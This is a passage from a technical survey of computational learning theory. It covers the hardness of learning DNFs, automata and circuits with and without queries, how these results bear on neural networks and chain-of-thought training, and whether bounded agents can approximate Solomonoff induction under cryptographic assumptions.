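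Now suppose a learner can learn all small CNFs with queries. We can use it to learn φ without queries. We create a key pair, sign each random example x, add the record of the check, and pass the result to the learner with the label φ(x). When the learner makes a query, we answer 0 if the signature or the record is invalid. If both are valid and x is one of our examples, we answer with the label we already have. We can't answer a query that has a valid signature on a new x, but the learner would have to forge a signature to make one.

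If there is a one-way function that even polynomial-size circuits can't invert, DNFs are either learnable from random examples alone or not learnable even with queries. This theorem covers only input distributions that small circuits can generate, but the hardness proofs for DNFs use such distributions. DNFs therefore stay hard with queries if, in addition, random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute, local generators exist, or sparse noisy parities are hard. By Vardi's proof, the hardness of LWE in subexponential time is also enough.

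Vardi's hard DNFs are small juntas, which are easy to learn with queries. But the version with signatures depends on all the bits of the signature and the record, so it isn't a small junta. DNFs with few terms are also learnable with queries. Blum and Rudich's algorithm learns a DNF with k terms on n variables in time polynomial in n and 2ᵏ, which is polynomial in n when k is at most about log n.

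In the signature proof, the learner can't generate the random examples itself because it can't sign new messages, whereas with the earlier ciphers Eve could make all her own examples. Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether queries help with DNFs when the learner can generate the examples itself.

Queries can be more powerful when the inputs are real numbers rather than bits. Every OR in a CNF is a halfspace, so a CNF is an intersection of halfspaces, and learning such intersections on bits stays hard with queries. But Servedio cites an algorithm by Kwek and Pitt that learns intersections of halfspaces on real inputs in essentially polynomial time, as long as the examples aren't too close to the boundaries. Unlike a learner restricted to bits, this algorithm can query points between the bit strings.

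### Regular expressions

Attias and colleagues used the either-or theorem to prove that short regular expressions are hard to learn with queries. A DNF and its translation into a regular expression accept the same n-bit strings, so a learner for regular expressions could pass its queries on unchanged.

L* doesn't contradict this, because the equivalent DFA can be exponentially larger than the expression. For example, the expression (0|1)\*1(0|1)(0|1) matches strings whose third symbol from the end is 1. The expression for the 20th symbol from the end is only a few times longer, but a DFA needs a separate state for each possible string of the last 20 symbols, which makes 2²⁰ states, or about a million.

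Many programming tools also allow intersections or complements in regular expressions. Attias and colleagues showed that these extended expressions can represent any Boolean formula with a modest increase in length. Kharitonov's result on formulas therefore implies that they are hard to learn with queries, even on uniformly random strings. Whether the same is true of plain expressions and NFAs is an open question.

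### Where queries still help

On uniformly random inputs, queries reduce the best known time for learning DNFs from n^O(log n) to polynomial. Jeffrey Jackson, who published the faster algorithm in 1997, proved that for any DNF with s terms and any distribution, some parity function has an absolute correlation of at least 1/(2s + 1) with the DNF. With 100 terms, this parity function or its negation is right at least 50.2 percent of the time. The learner finds such a function with a version of Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm, gives more weight to the inputs on which the function is wrong, and looks for another. It combines many of these weak predictors into an accurate one.

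Jackson's algorithm doesn't conflict with the either-or theorem. A random string almost never contains a valid signature, so on uniform inputs a learner can do well on the rules in that proof by always predicting 0.

In 2016, Marco Carmosino and colleagues found an algorithm that learns a larger class, AC⁰[p]. This class consists of polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates, plus gates that check whether the number of 1s among their inputs is divisible by a fixed prime p. With queries and uniform inputs, the algorithm takes quasipolynomial time, such as n^(log n).

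It reverses the argument about pseudorandom functions by turning a test for randomness into a learner. Razborov and Smolensky proved in 1987 that small AC⁰[p] circuits can't compute certain functions, and their proof gives an efficient test that separates the outputs of such circuits from most random tables of bits. As *Learning algorithms from circuit lower bounds* (2020) explains, Carmosino and colleagues apply such a test to a generator built from the unknown function f. The generator evaluates f on many overlapping selections of bits from a short seed. If f has a small AC⁰[p] circuit, the test distinguishes the results from random bits, so some value of f must be partly predictable from others. The learner uses this to predict f, but it must query f on the overlapping inputs.

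*Learning with distributional inverters* (2021) extends the algorithm to inputs whose bits are independent but not necessarily equally likely to be 0 or 1, and *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations* (2024) extends it to circuits with more powerful gates. According to *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs* (2023), nobody knew whether a test of this kind always gives a learner that uses only random examples from an unknown distribution. A much faster algorithm for AC⁰[p] is unlikely, because Kharitonov showed that quasipolynomial time is close to the best possible even without the divisibility gates, if factoring random Blum integers takes long enough.

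The advantage of queries also depends on labels that follow the target exactly. In agnostic learning, the labels needn't fit any rule in the class, and the learner only has to predict almost as well as the best rule in it. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that queries don't help agnostic learners that must handle every distribution, as *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) notes. Queries can still help when the distribution is fixed, such as the uniform distribution.

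In the following table, labels are exact and learners may be improper. "Hard" means that if any one of the listed problems is hard, no polynomial-time learner works for every input distribution.

| Class | Random examples | With queries | Assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions, parity functions, single halfspaces | Easy | Easy | None needed |
| DFAs, read-once formulas | Hard | Easy | RSA, quadratic residues or factoring |
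| Juntas on log N bits, polynomial-size decision trees | Hard | Easy | LWE, in subexponential time |
| DNFs with log n terms | Hard | Easy | Local generators or sparse noisy parities |
| Polynomial-size DNFs | Hard | Hard, but easy on uniform inputs | Random K-SAT, local generators, sparse noisy parities or LWE in subexponential time (with queries, also a one-way function) |
| AC⁰[p] circuits | Hard | Hard, but quasipolynomial on uniform inputs | Same as for polynomial-size DNFs |
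| Regular expressions | Hard | Hard, unknown on uniform inputs | Same as for polynomial-size DNFs |
| NFAs | Hard | Hard, unknown on uniform inputs | RSA, quadratic residues or factoring |
| Unions or intersections of a growing number of DFAs | Hard | Hard | RSA, quadratic residues or factoring |
| Formulas, constant-depth threshold circuits | Hard | Hard, even on uniform inputs | RSA, quadratic residues or factoring |
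| Polynomial-size circuits | Hard | Hard, even on uniform inputs | Any one-way function |

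## Do the hardness results apply to machine learning in practice?

Neural networks translate languages, write programs and prove theorems, and the rules behind these tasks are surely more complicated than a small DFA. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that critics often cite such successes to dismiss hardness results that allow any input distribution, including their own, as irrelevant to real machine learning.

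A network can learn many DFAs from many distributions without succeeding on all of them, so its successes do not contradict the hardness theorems. How much the theorems matter in practice depends on how common the hard cases are and whether real training data contain more than inputs and labels.

### Typical automata

The DFAs in Kearns and Valiant's proof decrypt messages, and few practical tasks resemble decryption. *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) studies automata that are partly random. An adversary chooses the transitions between the n states, but a fair coin flip determines whether each state accepts or rejects. The learner watches the automaton read random bits. At each step, the learner predicts whether the new state accepts, then sees the correct answer. It may instead answer "don't know", which sends the automaton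 back to its start state.

Whatever the transitions are, with probability at least 1 − δ the coin flips give an automaton that the algorithm can learn. In that case the algorithm never makes a wrong prediction, and its expected number of "don't know" answers is at most proportional to (n⁵/δ²) log(n/δ). This bound is polynomial, but for 64 states and δ = 0.01 it is about 10¹⁴ times a constant. A second algorithm works without resets but makes some wrong predictions.

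The first algorithm identifies a state by the labels of the states that can be reached from it. The learner can't see which state the automaton is in, but it can record the labels that follow the inputs 0, 1, 00, 01 and so on. Because the labels are random, any two states very probably have different records if the records cover enough steps.

Kearns and Valiant's DFAs accept only strings of one fixed length, so the labels before the last symbol would all be rejections and wouldn't help the learner. Freund and colleagues conclude that complicated transitions can't be the only reason automata are hard to learn, at least when the inputs are random.

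Much less is known if the learner gets only one label per string, even when the transitions are random too. Fish and Reyzin (2017) wrote in *Open Problem* that, for uniformly random strings, nobody had found an algorithm faster than brute force or proved a non-trivial lower bound. The problem was still open in October 2025. Kontorovich (2009) announced an efficient algorithm for automata with random labels and arbitrary input distributions in *Random DFAs are Efficiently PAC Learnable*, but he withdrew the paper after Dana Angluin and Lev Reyzin found an error. Angluin and Chen give an efficient algorithm for random DFAs in *Learning a Random DFA from Uniform Strings and State Information*, but their learner also receives information about the automaton's states.

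### Learning from averages

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its average error on a batch of examples. In the statistical query (SQ) model, a learner sees only averages. It chooses a function of the input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the input distribution, with an error of at most τ. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 proof by Abbe and colleagues that gradient descent with large batches or imprecise gradients is exactly as powerful as SQ learning.

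SQ learners can't efficiently learn parity functions, and the proof needs no cryptographic assumption. Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown set of 50 out of 100 random bits. There are about 10²⁹ such functions, and any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs. For any one query, at most 1/τ² of these functions give an average that differs by more than τ from the average for random labels. With τ = 0.001, a query can therefore rule out at most a million functions, and the learner may need about 10²³ queries. Gaussian elimination needs little more than 100 examples, because it uses each example as an equation.

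A DFA with 201 states can compute the parity of any subset of 100 bits. Small DFAs are therefore hard for SQ learners even on uniformly random inputs, where Kearns and Valiant's theorem doesn't apply. In 2010, Angluin and colleagues proved that completely random DFAs are also hard for SQ learners if an adversary chooses the input distribution. They showed that a random DFA very probably contains a hard parity function, and that the adversary can choose inputs on which the DFA computes it.

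Giapitzakis and colleagues found a similar difficulty in semiautomata, which are DFAs without a fixed start state or accepting states. The learner must predict the final state from a start state and a string. In their construction, each symbol corresponds to a pair of states, and in each machine a coin flip decides whether the symbol swaps them or does nothing. If two such machines with N states read the same T random symbols from the same random start state, the probability that they finish in the same state differs from 1/N by at most (1 − 1/(2N))ᵀ.

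For 20 states and 2,400 symbols, this difference is less than 10⁻²⁶. With N states, the construction gives N! machines, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for N = 20, and averages give almost no information about which one is the target. The inputs are uniformly random, so the difficulty doesn't depend on specially made data. However, the machines need a very large alphabet, with size at least proportional to N³ ln N. Also, a learner that saw the state after every symbol could copy the transitions into a table.

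### Labels for every next symbol

Language models learn by predicting what comes next at every position in a text, so each string provides many labels. Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, asked whether such labels make DFAs learnable. Their learner receives only strings that the target DFA accepts, with labels for every prefix of each string. The labels show whether the target accepts the prefix and which next symbols can still lead to an accepted string.

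These labels make conjunctions much easier to learn. For the rule "x₁ AND NOT x₃" on four bits, the labels on the accepted string 1100 show that the first bit must be 1, the third must be 0, and the other two can be either, so a single example reveals the whole rule. With ordinary labels, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of bits.

But any rule can be changed slightly so that the labels become almost useless. Bhattamishra and colleagues do this by adding one bit to the end of the input. The padded rule accepts if this bit is 1 or if the original rule accepts the bits before it.

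| Bits read so far | Allowed next by the original rule | Allowed next by the padded rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 110 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 1100 (accepted by the original rule) | Nothing | 0 or 1 |
| 1010 (rejected by the original rule) | Nothing | 1 |

Under the padded rule, any beginning can still lead to an accepted string, because the last bit can be 1. Only the label for whether the last bit can be 0 depends on the target, and it equals the original label. Anyone with ordinary labelled examples can therefore append a 1 to each input, fill in all the other labels and run a learner for next-symbol labels. To classify a new input, they check whether the hypothesis allows a 0 after it.

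For N-bit inputs, padding adds at most N + 1 states to the DFA, so Kearns and Valiant's theorem still applies. The result also applies to formulas and to improper learners such as neural networks, even if the learner also receives rejected strings. The same three researchers argued in a 2023 workshop paper that learning in this setting was feasible in polynomial time, but they now say that was incorrect.

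### Learning from intermediate steps

Next-symbol labels show which strings remain possible, but not how the target reaches its answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) compares learners that see only final answers with learners that also see the intermediate steps. The targets in the paper apply one simple rule repeatedly, each time adding one bit to the end of the string, much as a language model adds words to a text.

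Suppose the rule is "append 1 if the last two bits are both 0, otherwise append 0". Starting from 10, three steps append 0, 1 and 0. A learner that is shown only the final bit gets one example, in which 10 leads to 0, while a learner that is shown every step gets three examples of the rule itself: 10 is followed by 0, 00 by 1, and 01 by 0. This rule is a halfspace, so linear programming can find weights that fit all the steps.

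Each step applies a halfspace to the last d bits. If the training data includes the steps, learning takes time polynomial in the input length, the number of steps and d. The same class has no efficient learner when the steps are omitted, assuming constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn, because repeated halfspaces can simulate such circuits.

Joshi and colleagues also constructed a class that can express any program. A learner that sees the program's steps can learn this class in time polynomial in the program's running time, and the number of examples it needs depends mainly on the program's length. The class includes decryption programs, but the result doesn't help Eve because she can't write down the steps of Alice's decryption without the key.

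In the earlier RSA example, anyone who saw Alice's steps could work out the key. Her running products for the ciphertext 13 are 13, 52, 2 and 7, which show that she skipped the third number in the list. So Valiant's remark that a teacher could convey a complicated concept by breaking it into simple ones holds even for ciphers, as long as the teacher knows the key.

### Steps from several sources

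Training sets often combine solutions from different sources. MathInstruct, for example, merges 13 collections, some with worked explanations and others with executable programs. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi and colleagues proved that such a mixture can leave a class hard to learn, even if every step is correct and the steps from any single source would make it easy.

For example, we can multiply out the DNF "(a AND b) OR (c AND d)" into an AND of four ORs, as before. Suppose one source evaluates the two ANDs and another evaluates the four ORs. If the first source shows its steps only for rejected inputs, those steps are always 0, 0. If the second shows its steps only for accepted inputs, they are always 1, 1, 1, 1. In both cases, the learner could have worked out the steps from the labels alone.

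Knowing which source explained each example doesn't help. A learner that trains one predictor per source may get one that always accepts and one that always rejects. For each new input, one of them is right, but choosing between them is as hard as the original problem.

Two sources are enough for this theorem. In a second theorem, each source is equally likely to explain any input, but the learner doesn't know which source explained which input. The sources all check the same list of conditions, and an accepted input satisfies exactly one of them. Since each source starts at a different place in the list, the position of the single 1 in the steps is random and carries no information. This proof needs a growing number of sources. If someone sorted the examples by source, the steps from a single source would be enough to learn the target. Both theorems assume either that local generators exist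 or that certain lattice problems take nearly exponential time even for quantum computers.

The difficulty also disappears if the learner can choose which examples to have explained and a single source explains each batch, even if the source changes between batches. The learner trains a series of rough predictors, each concentrating on the mistakes of earlier ones, as in Jackson's algorithm for DNFs. If each predictor is wrong on at most a quarter of the examples, weighted by their current importance, a weighted vote of 97 predictors is enough to classify a million training examples correctly.

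The sources in the hardness proofs together effectively hide information, and ordinary sources may hinder learning much less. Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to compute the parity of 50, 75 or 90 hidden bits out of 100. The intermediate steps gave the running parity after each hidden bit. The order of the hidden bits was the same for every example in one condition and random for each example in the other, and even 50 bits have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders. Each training iteration used 256 new examples, and the researchers ran every setting three times.

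Even with random orders, the networks reached 100 percent accuracy on new inputs, but they needed more iterations. The number of examples needed for 95 percent accuracy grew almost in proportion to the number of hidden bits with random orders, but hardly depended on it with a fixed order. In a fixed order, whether the running parity changes at a given step always depends on the same input bit, while in a random order, the steps of one example reveal only how many of the hidden bits are 1.

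Steps can help even when they contain many errors. If each of 50 steps goes wrong with probability 25 percent, and later steps build on the errors, the final answer is correct with probability only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ above one half, so final answers are practically useless as labels. But a simple algorithm can still find k hidden bits out of d from the steps, using a number of examples roughly proportional to k log d, whatever order the steps follow in each example.

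### What practical success can show

Much of the training data for language models contains steps like these. Joshi and colleagues note that early training text includes derivations and worked solutions, and that later training adds questions with step-by-step answers. A model that learns to solve equations from such data gets more help than the learners in Kearns and Valiant's theorem, so its success isn't evidence against the theorem.

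Success on bare labels wouldn't refute the theorem either, because the theorem assumes that RSA is secure. A network that learned to decrypt from Eve's examples would break RSA and so show that this assumption is false. Networks can succeed on any number of everyday tasks without casting doubt on it.

We also can't use the theorems to identify which everyday tasks are hard or to predict that a particular network will fail to learn a particular automaton. Goldberg and colleagues note that nobody knows whether problems that are hard in the worst case stay hard on typical inputs, and that restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms. The results on parity functions come closer to supporting predictions about practice, since they concern gradient descent and uniformly random inputs, but they apply only when the network is given no intermediate steps.

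If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorems rule out general guarantees of efficient learning, however well existing networks perform. A guarantee requires further assumptions about the rule, the inputs or the training data. Joshi and colleagues defend hardness results as a guide in the search for assumptions under which efficient learning is provably possible.

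## Can a bounded agent imitate an ideal Bayesian predictor?

With unlimited computing time, a learner can master any of the hard classes by testing every rule against the data. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff extended this idea to every pattern that a computer program can produce. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* presents his method as a general theoretical ideal for predicting sequences from a computable process. If one-way functions exist, a bounded agent (one whose computing time is polynomial in the problem size) can't match this ideal even on some sources with short, fast programs. If one-way functions don't exist, the agent can come close to the ideal on nearly all sequences that efficient programs produce.

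### A prior over all programs

A Bayesian predictor gives each hypothesis a weight, called its prior. It multiplies this weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to the data so far, then predicts with the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions. In Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are programs. A program of s bits has prior weight 2⁻ˢ, the probability that s fair coin flips produce it, so shorter programs get more weight.

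Suppose a computer has only four programs. Program 0 prints 0s forever, program 10 prints 0101..., program 110 prints 001001..., and program 111 prints random bits. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If the true sequence is 001001..., the predictions begin as follows.

| Seen so far | Next bit | Probability given to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 15/16 |
| 0 | 0 | 7/10 |
| 00 | 1 | 3/14 |
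| 001 | 0 | 17/18 |

The predictor gets the third bit wrong because the program that prints only 0s still has the most weight. After that, only 110 and 111 fit the data, and 111 loses half its weight with each further bit.

The product of the four probabilities is 17/128. However long the sequence gets, the product can't fall below 1/8, because the true program has weight 1/8 and predicts every bit correctly. The log loss of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability assigned to the bit that occurred, so the total log loss is at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the length of the program 110.

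The full version uses a universal machine, which can run any program. Let M(x) be the probability that this machine prints a sequence starting with x when its input is a string of coin flips. If the source is a program of s bits that prints x with probability μ(x), then

M(x) ≥ 2⁻ˢ μ(x),

because the coin flips spell out this program with probability 2⁻ˢ. Taking logarithms, the predictor's total log loss exceeds the source's own by at most s bits. (A source that flips fair coins has a loss of its own of one bit per symbol, which nobody can avoid.)

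If the source isn't random, every wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, because the predictor gave the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2. So a deterministic program of 1,000 bits causes at most 1,000 mistakes. For random sources, Goldberg and colleagues split the expected excess loss into one Kullback–Leibler divergence per symbol, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. By Pinsker's inequality, a forecast that is off by 0.1 has a divergence of at least 0.029 bits. A source of 1,000 bits can therefore cause at most about 34,700 such forecasts on average, even in an endless sequence.

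In a stream of labelled examples, x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, the inputs may follow no rule, and then no short program produces the whole stream. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) showed in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that the labels are still predictable. They take the probability that the predictor gives to the wrong label, raise it to any fixed power above 1, and sum over all labels. If f runs within a fixed computable time limit, this sum is at most polynomial in the length of f's program.

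### A 128-bit secret

Let f be a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key, and let the inputs be random. A Bayesian who knows everything but the key can start with equal weight on all 2¹²⁸ keys and predict the label produced by most of the keys that fit the labels seen so far. Whenever the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining keys produced the wrong label, and the Bayesian eliminates them. This can happen at most 128 times before only the true key is left.

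In a typical run, each label rules out about half of the remaining keys, whether or not the vote was right. The Bayesian therefore does little better than guessing for about the first 128 labels, makes about 64 mistakes, and then makes almost none. An efficient predictor also starts by guessing, but it never gets better. After a million labels on new inputs, it has made about 500,000 mistakes. If it did noticeably better, we could use it to distinguish the function from a random one, as in the proof that circuits are hard to learn with queries.

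The Bayesian's first vote alone requires evaluating about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. At 10¹⁸ keys a second this takes about 10¹³ years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. (Strictly speaking, the definition of a pseudorandom function concerns what happens as the key grows. For 128 bits, the comparison assumes that no attack on the function is much faster than trying every key.)

The efficient predictor has no feasible way to find the right hypothesis, even though a program that contains the key predicts every label in a fraction of a second. *The program is still there* (2026) gives a similar result for compression. If one-way functions exist, there are strings of ℓ² bits that a fast program of little more than ℓ bits can print, but no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program half as long as the string. With ℓ = 1,000, the string has a million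 bits and a program of roughly 1,000 bits, but the search almost always fails to find even one of 500,000 bits. So a bounded agent can't always follow Occam's razor, even roughly.

### Uncomputable and intractable

More fundamentally, no program can compute Solomonoff induction's predictions. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) analyses how far from computable they are. To estimate M(x), a computer can run all programs in parallel and add 2⁻ˢ whenever a program of s bits has printed x. The total rises towards M(x), but some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, so nobody can tell how much is still missing. The same is true of the predictions, which are ratios of such totals. Leike and Hutter call them limit computable, meaning that an algorithm can give better and better answers, but nobody can tell how good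 the current one is.

To see why no program can do better, suppose one could compute the predictions exactly. We could then use it to generate a sequence in which each symbol is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor would lose at least one bit on every symbol, so its total loss would grow without limit. But the sequence would have a program of finite length, and the predictor's total loss can't exceed that length.

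Legg (2006) showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the same trick works against every computable predictor. For any such predictor p, a program only a constant number of bits longer than p generates a sequence on which p is always wrong. So a predictor that eventually learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must be at least about n bits long. Legg also constructed predictors of about this length that learn all these sequences.

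Beyond a certain n, mathematicians can't prove that any particular program is such a predictor. If a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs, find it and output the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, but the predictor has no description much shorter than n bits. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable formal systems.

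These limits come from sequences that take an extremely long time to compute. If the source needs fewer than 2ⁿ steps to print its first n bits, one simple predictor eventually learns the sequence, however long the source's program is. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts the next bit from the first program that agrees with the data. This predictor is computable, but after 50 bits it takes about 5 × 10³⁰ steps, or 160,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps a second.

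Marcus Hutter's AIXItl, a computable version of his agent AIXI, is equally impractical. AIXI extends Solomonoff induction to agents that act and receive rewards. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, so it is uncomputable too. AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. It keeps those it has proved never overestimate their future reward, and in each step it follows the one with the highest estimate. This takes about t × 2ˡ steps per decision. If l is large enough for a program to contain a 128-bit key, 2ˡ is more than 10³⁸.

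Leonid Levin's universal search, which runs all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time, is similarly slow. It takes up to 2ˡ times as long as the best program of l bits. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) points out, following Solomonoff, that experience can reduce this factor, because an agent can describe new programs more briefly by reusing parts of old ones. But experience doesn't help with a randomly chosen key, which has nothing in common with earlier keys.

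Legg notes that his results also hold if we count computing time. But his hard sequence is specific to one predictor, and computing it involves running that predictor, so a somewhat slower predictor could learn it. A pseudorandom function with a random key defeats all polynomial-time predictors, including those that run far longer than the function.

### Easy to sample, hard to condition

A natural way to make Solomonoff induction feasible is to limit the running time of the programs in the prior. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) uses the time-bounded universal distribution, which Impagliazzo and Levin introduced in 1990. We sample from this distribution by giving a universal machine t random bits as input, running it for t steps, and taking whatever it has printed.

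The error bound is almost unchanged. If a source has a d-bit program that runs well within the time limit, the random input starts with that program with probability about 2⁻ᵈ. The average divergence from the true probabilities over m predictions is therefore at most proportional to d/m. This version of the ideal predictor is also computable, since there are only 2ᵗ possible inputs to try.

Anyone can sample from this distribution by flipping t coins and running the machine. But to predict, an agent needs samples that start with the data it has already seen. It could draw many samples and discard the others. This works well for the small computer with four programs, because about one sample in seven starts with 001. But if the data contain 100 random inputs of 128 bits each, a sample matches them with a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁸⁰⁰.

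If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can replace this trial and error. Suppose a source draws a random key for a pseudorandom function and then prints random inputs with their labels. Its program is short because it doesn't contain the key. By the error bound, after enough examples, nearly all samples that continue the data have the correct next label. Anyone who could draw such samples efficiently could therefore predict a pseudorandom function.

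*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) points out this contrast and shows that samples can be useful even if they don't continue the data. In its setting, an unknown polynomial-time process produces the inputs, which may depend on each other in complicated ways. The labels follow a fixed rule from a known class. The relevant measure of the class is its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. The learner has a subroutine that finds a rule in the class to fit given labels.

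Their learner uses samples from a universal distribution as stand-ins for the unknown inputs. For T inputs and a process with a program of K bits, its expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to

d log T + d × 2^(K + 2 log K).

For a fixed process, the number of mistakes therefore grows only logarithmically with T. A learner that takes time exponential in T can replace the second term with about dK. The efficient learner's running time is polynomial in Tᵈ, so it is practical only for classes whose VC dimension d is small. A pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key belongs to a class whose VC dimension could be as high as 128, so this result doesn't threaten cryptography.

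### Prediction without one-way functions

If one-way functions don't exist, an agent can continue the data efficiently. A program that prints random outputs turns its coin flips, called the seed, into an output. The function from seeds to the first part of the output is easy to compute, so without one-way functions, some efficient algorithm can invert it on typical outputs. Impagliazzo and Luby proved in 1989 that such an algorithm can even choose almost uniformly among all the seeds that lead to a given output.

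To predict, the agent finds a random seed that would have produced the data so far, runs the program again with this seed, and reads the next bit. With the four-program computer and the data 001, suitable seeds start with either 110 or 111001. The first kind is eight times as common, so the agent picks it with probability 8/9 and then predicts 0. With the second kind, the next bit is 0 half the time. The total probability of a 0 is 8/9 + 1/18 = 17/18, as in the table.

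Impagliazzo and Levin suggested in 1990 that this kind of prediction, which they called universal extrapolation, is possible if one-way functions don't exist, but they didn't give details. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states their theorem for the recovery of seeds, which is possible if and only if one-way functions don't exist. In their 2023 paper, Hirahara and Nanashima applied the method to the universal machine and proved that the resulting predictor works without any knowledge of the source. (Their theorems concern functions that are hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths, not necessarily for all large ones.)

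The predictor is efficient only on average, because some data are very hard to trace back to a seed. Hirahara and Nanashima measure this difficulty by computational depth. A string's depth is −log₂ of its probability under the time-bounded universal distribution, minus its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs it, with no time limit). Deep strings have short programs that take a very long time to run. The predictor's running time is exponential in the depth, but an efficient process rarely produces deep strings. If t is large enough, the probability that the depth exceeds log t + k is at most proportional to 2⁻ᵏ.

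Imitating a source can be less accurate than always predicting its most likely label. If a label is 1 with probability 2/3, always answering 1 is right two thirds of the time. An agent that imitates the source answers 1 only two thirds of the time, so it is right with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. Hirahara and Nanashima therefore draw many continuations and take the majority. For typical sources, this gives an efficient agnostic learner, which predicts almost as well as the best possible rule.

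One-way functions are provably the only obstacle to several kinds of average-case learning. If one-way functions don't exist, agents can efficiently imitate sources with a changing hidden state and learn agnostically from random examples. Both tasks are infeasible in general if one-way functions do exist.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Nobody knows whether one-way functions exist. In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in how hard NP problems are and what cryptography is possible. The last column shows whether an efficient algorithm can predict sequences from unknown efficient sources in each world.

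| World | What is true there | Universal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP | Possible |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but NP problems are easy on typical inputs | Possible for every efficient source |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on typical inputs, but one-way functions don't exist | Possible for typical efficient sources |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Impossible |
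| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Impossible |

For Heuristica, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, constructed a single algorithm that predicts any sequence from an unknown program of s bits with running time t. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in t and is accurate at all but a small fraction of positions. It needs a fast way to estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time, which exists if NP problems are easy on typical inputs. For a fixed accuracy, a version that knows the sequence's length in advance needs only a number of symbols proportional to s, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

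The main difficulty was that the earlier predictor could take time exponential in s, because data from an s-bit source can have a depth close to s. Goldberg and colleagues explain that the new algorithm divides the data into blocks. The universal machine receives all earlier blocks as extra input, and the predictor has to find a seed only for the current block. The block depths add up to little more than the depth of the whole, apart from an extra term of about log t per block. If a depth of 1,000 is spread over 100 blocks, the average block has a depth of 10 plus this term. The exponential factor then falls from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) times a power of t.

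Most cryptographers think we live in Cryptomania, and we do if RSA or LWE-based encryption is secure. If both were broken, we might still live in Minicrypt, where universal prediction is just as infeasible. An efficient universal predictor is possible only if every candidate one-way function turns out not to be one-way.

Pessiland may also be impossible, in which case one-way functions would exist whenever NP problems are hard on typical inputs. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) reduces this question to estimating the length of the shortest program that does well in agnostic learning. The paper uses a number ℓ that measures how much advice it takes to sample the data. One-way functions don't exist if and only if this length is easy to estimate within a factor proportional to ℓ on typical instances. NP problems are hard on typical inputs if and only if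 the length is hard to estimate within a slightly smaller factor, ℓ^(1−o(1)). Closing the gap between the two factors would rule out Pessiland.

### What remains of the Bayesian ideal

If one-way functions exist, no bounded agent behaves like Solomonoff induction in every environment. Someone who modeled a bounded agent as an ideal Bayesian would expect it to make at most 128 mistakes on the pseudorandom function, but the agent would be wrong about half the time. Neither more experience nor any feasible increase in computing power would change this.

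A bounded agent can still act like an ideal Bayesian predictor in some simpler environments. Voitovych and colleagues study linear dynamical systems, in which the next state is a fixed but unknown matrix times the current state, plus random noise. An agent with a Gaussian prior over the matrix's entries can efficiently sample continuations of the data. So whether a bounded agent can act like a Bayesian depends on its prior and its environment, and it isn't enough that a short program can describe the environment.

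The ideal Bayesian still predicts well despite the hardness results. Its 128 mistakes are far fewer than 500,000, and we can use its predictions as a standard for other agents even if none can match them. Perfect play in chess is a useful standard in the same way, although no computer can work out the perfect move in every position.

The ideal is much less useful, however, as advice to a bounded agent. After a few hundred labels, an ideal Bayesian is almost certain of the next one. A bounded agent that gives each label a probability of 50 percent has missed nothing it could have worked out in time. If it were as confident as the ideal Bayesian, it would still be wrong about half the time.

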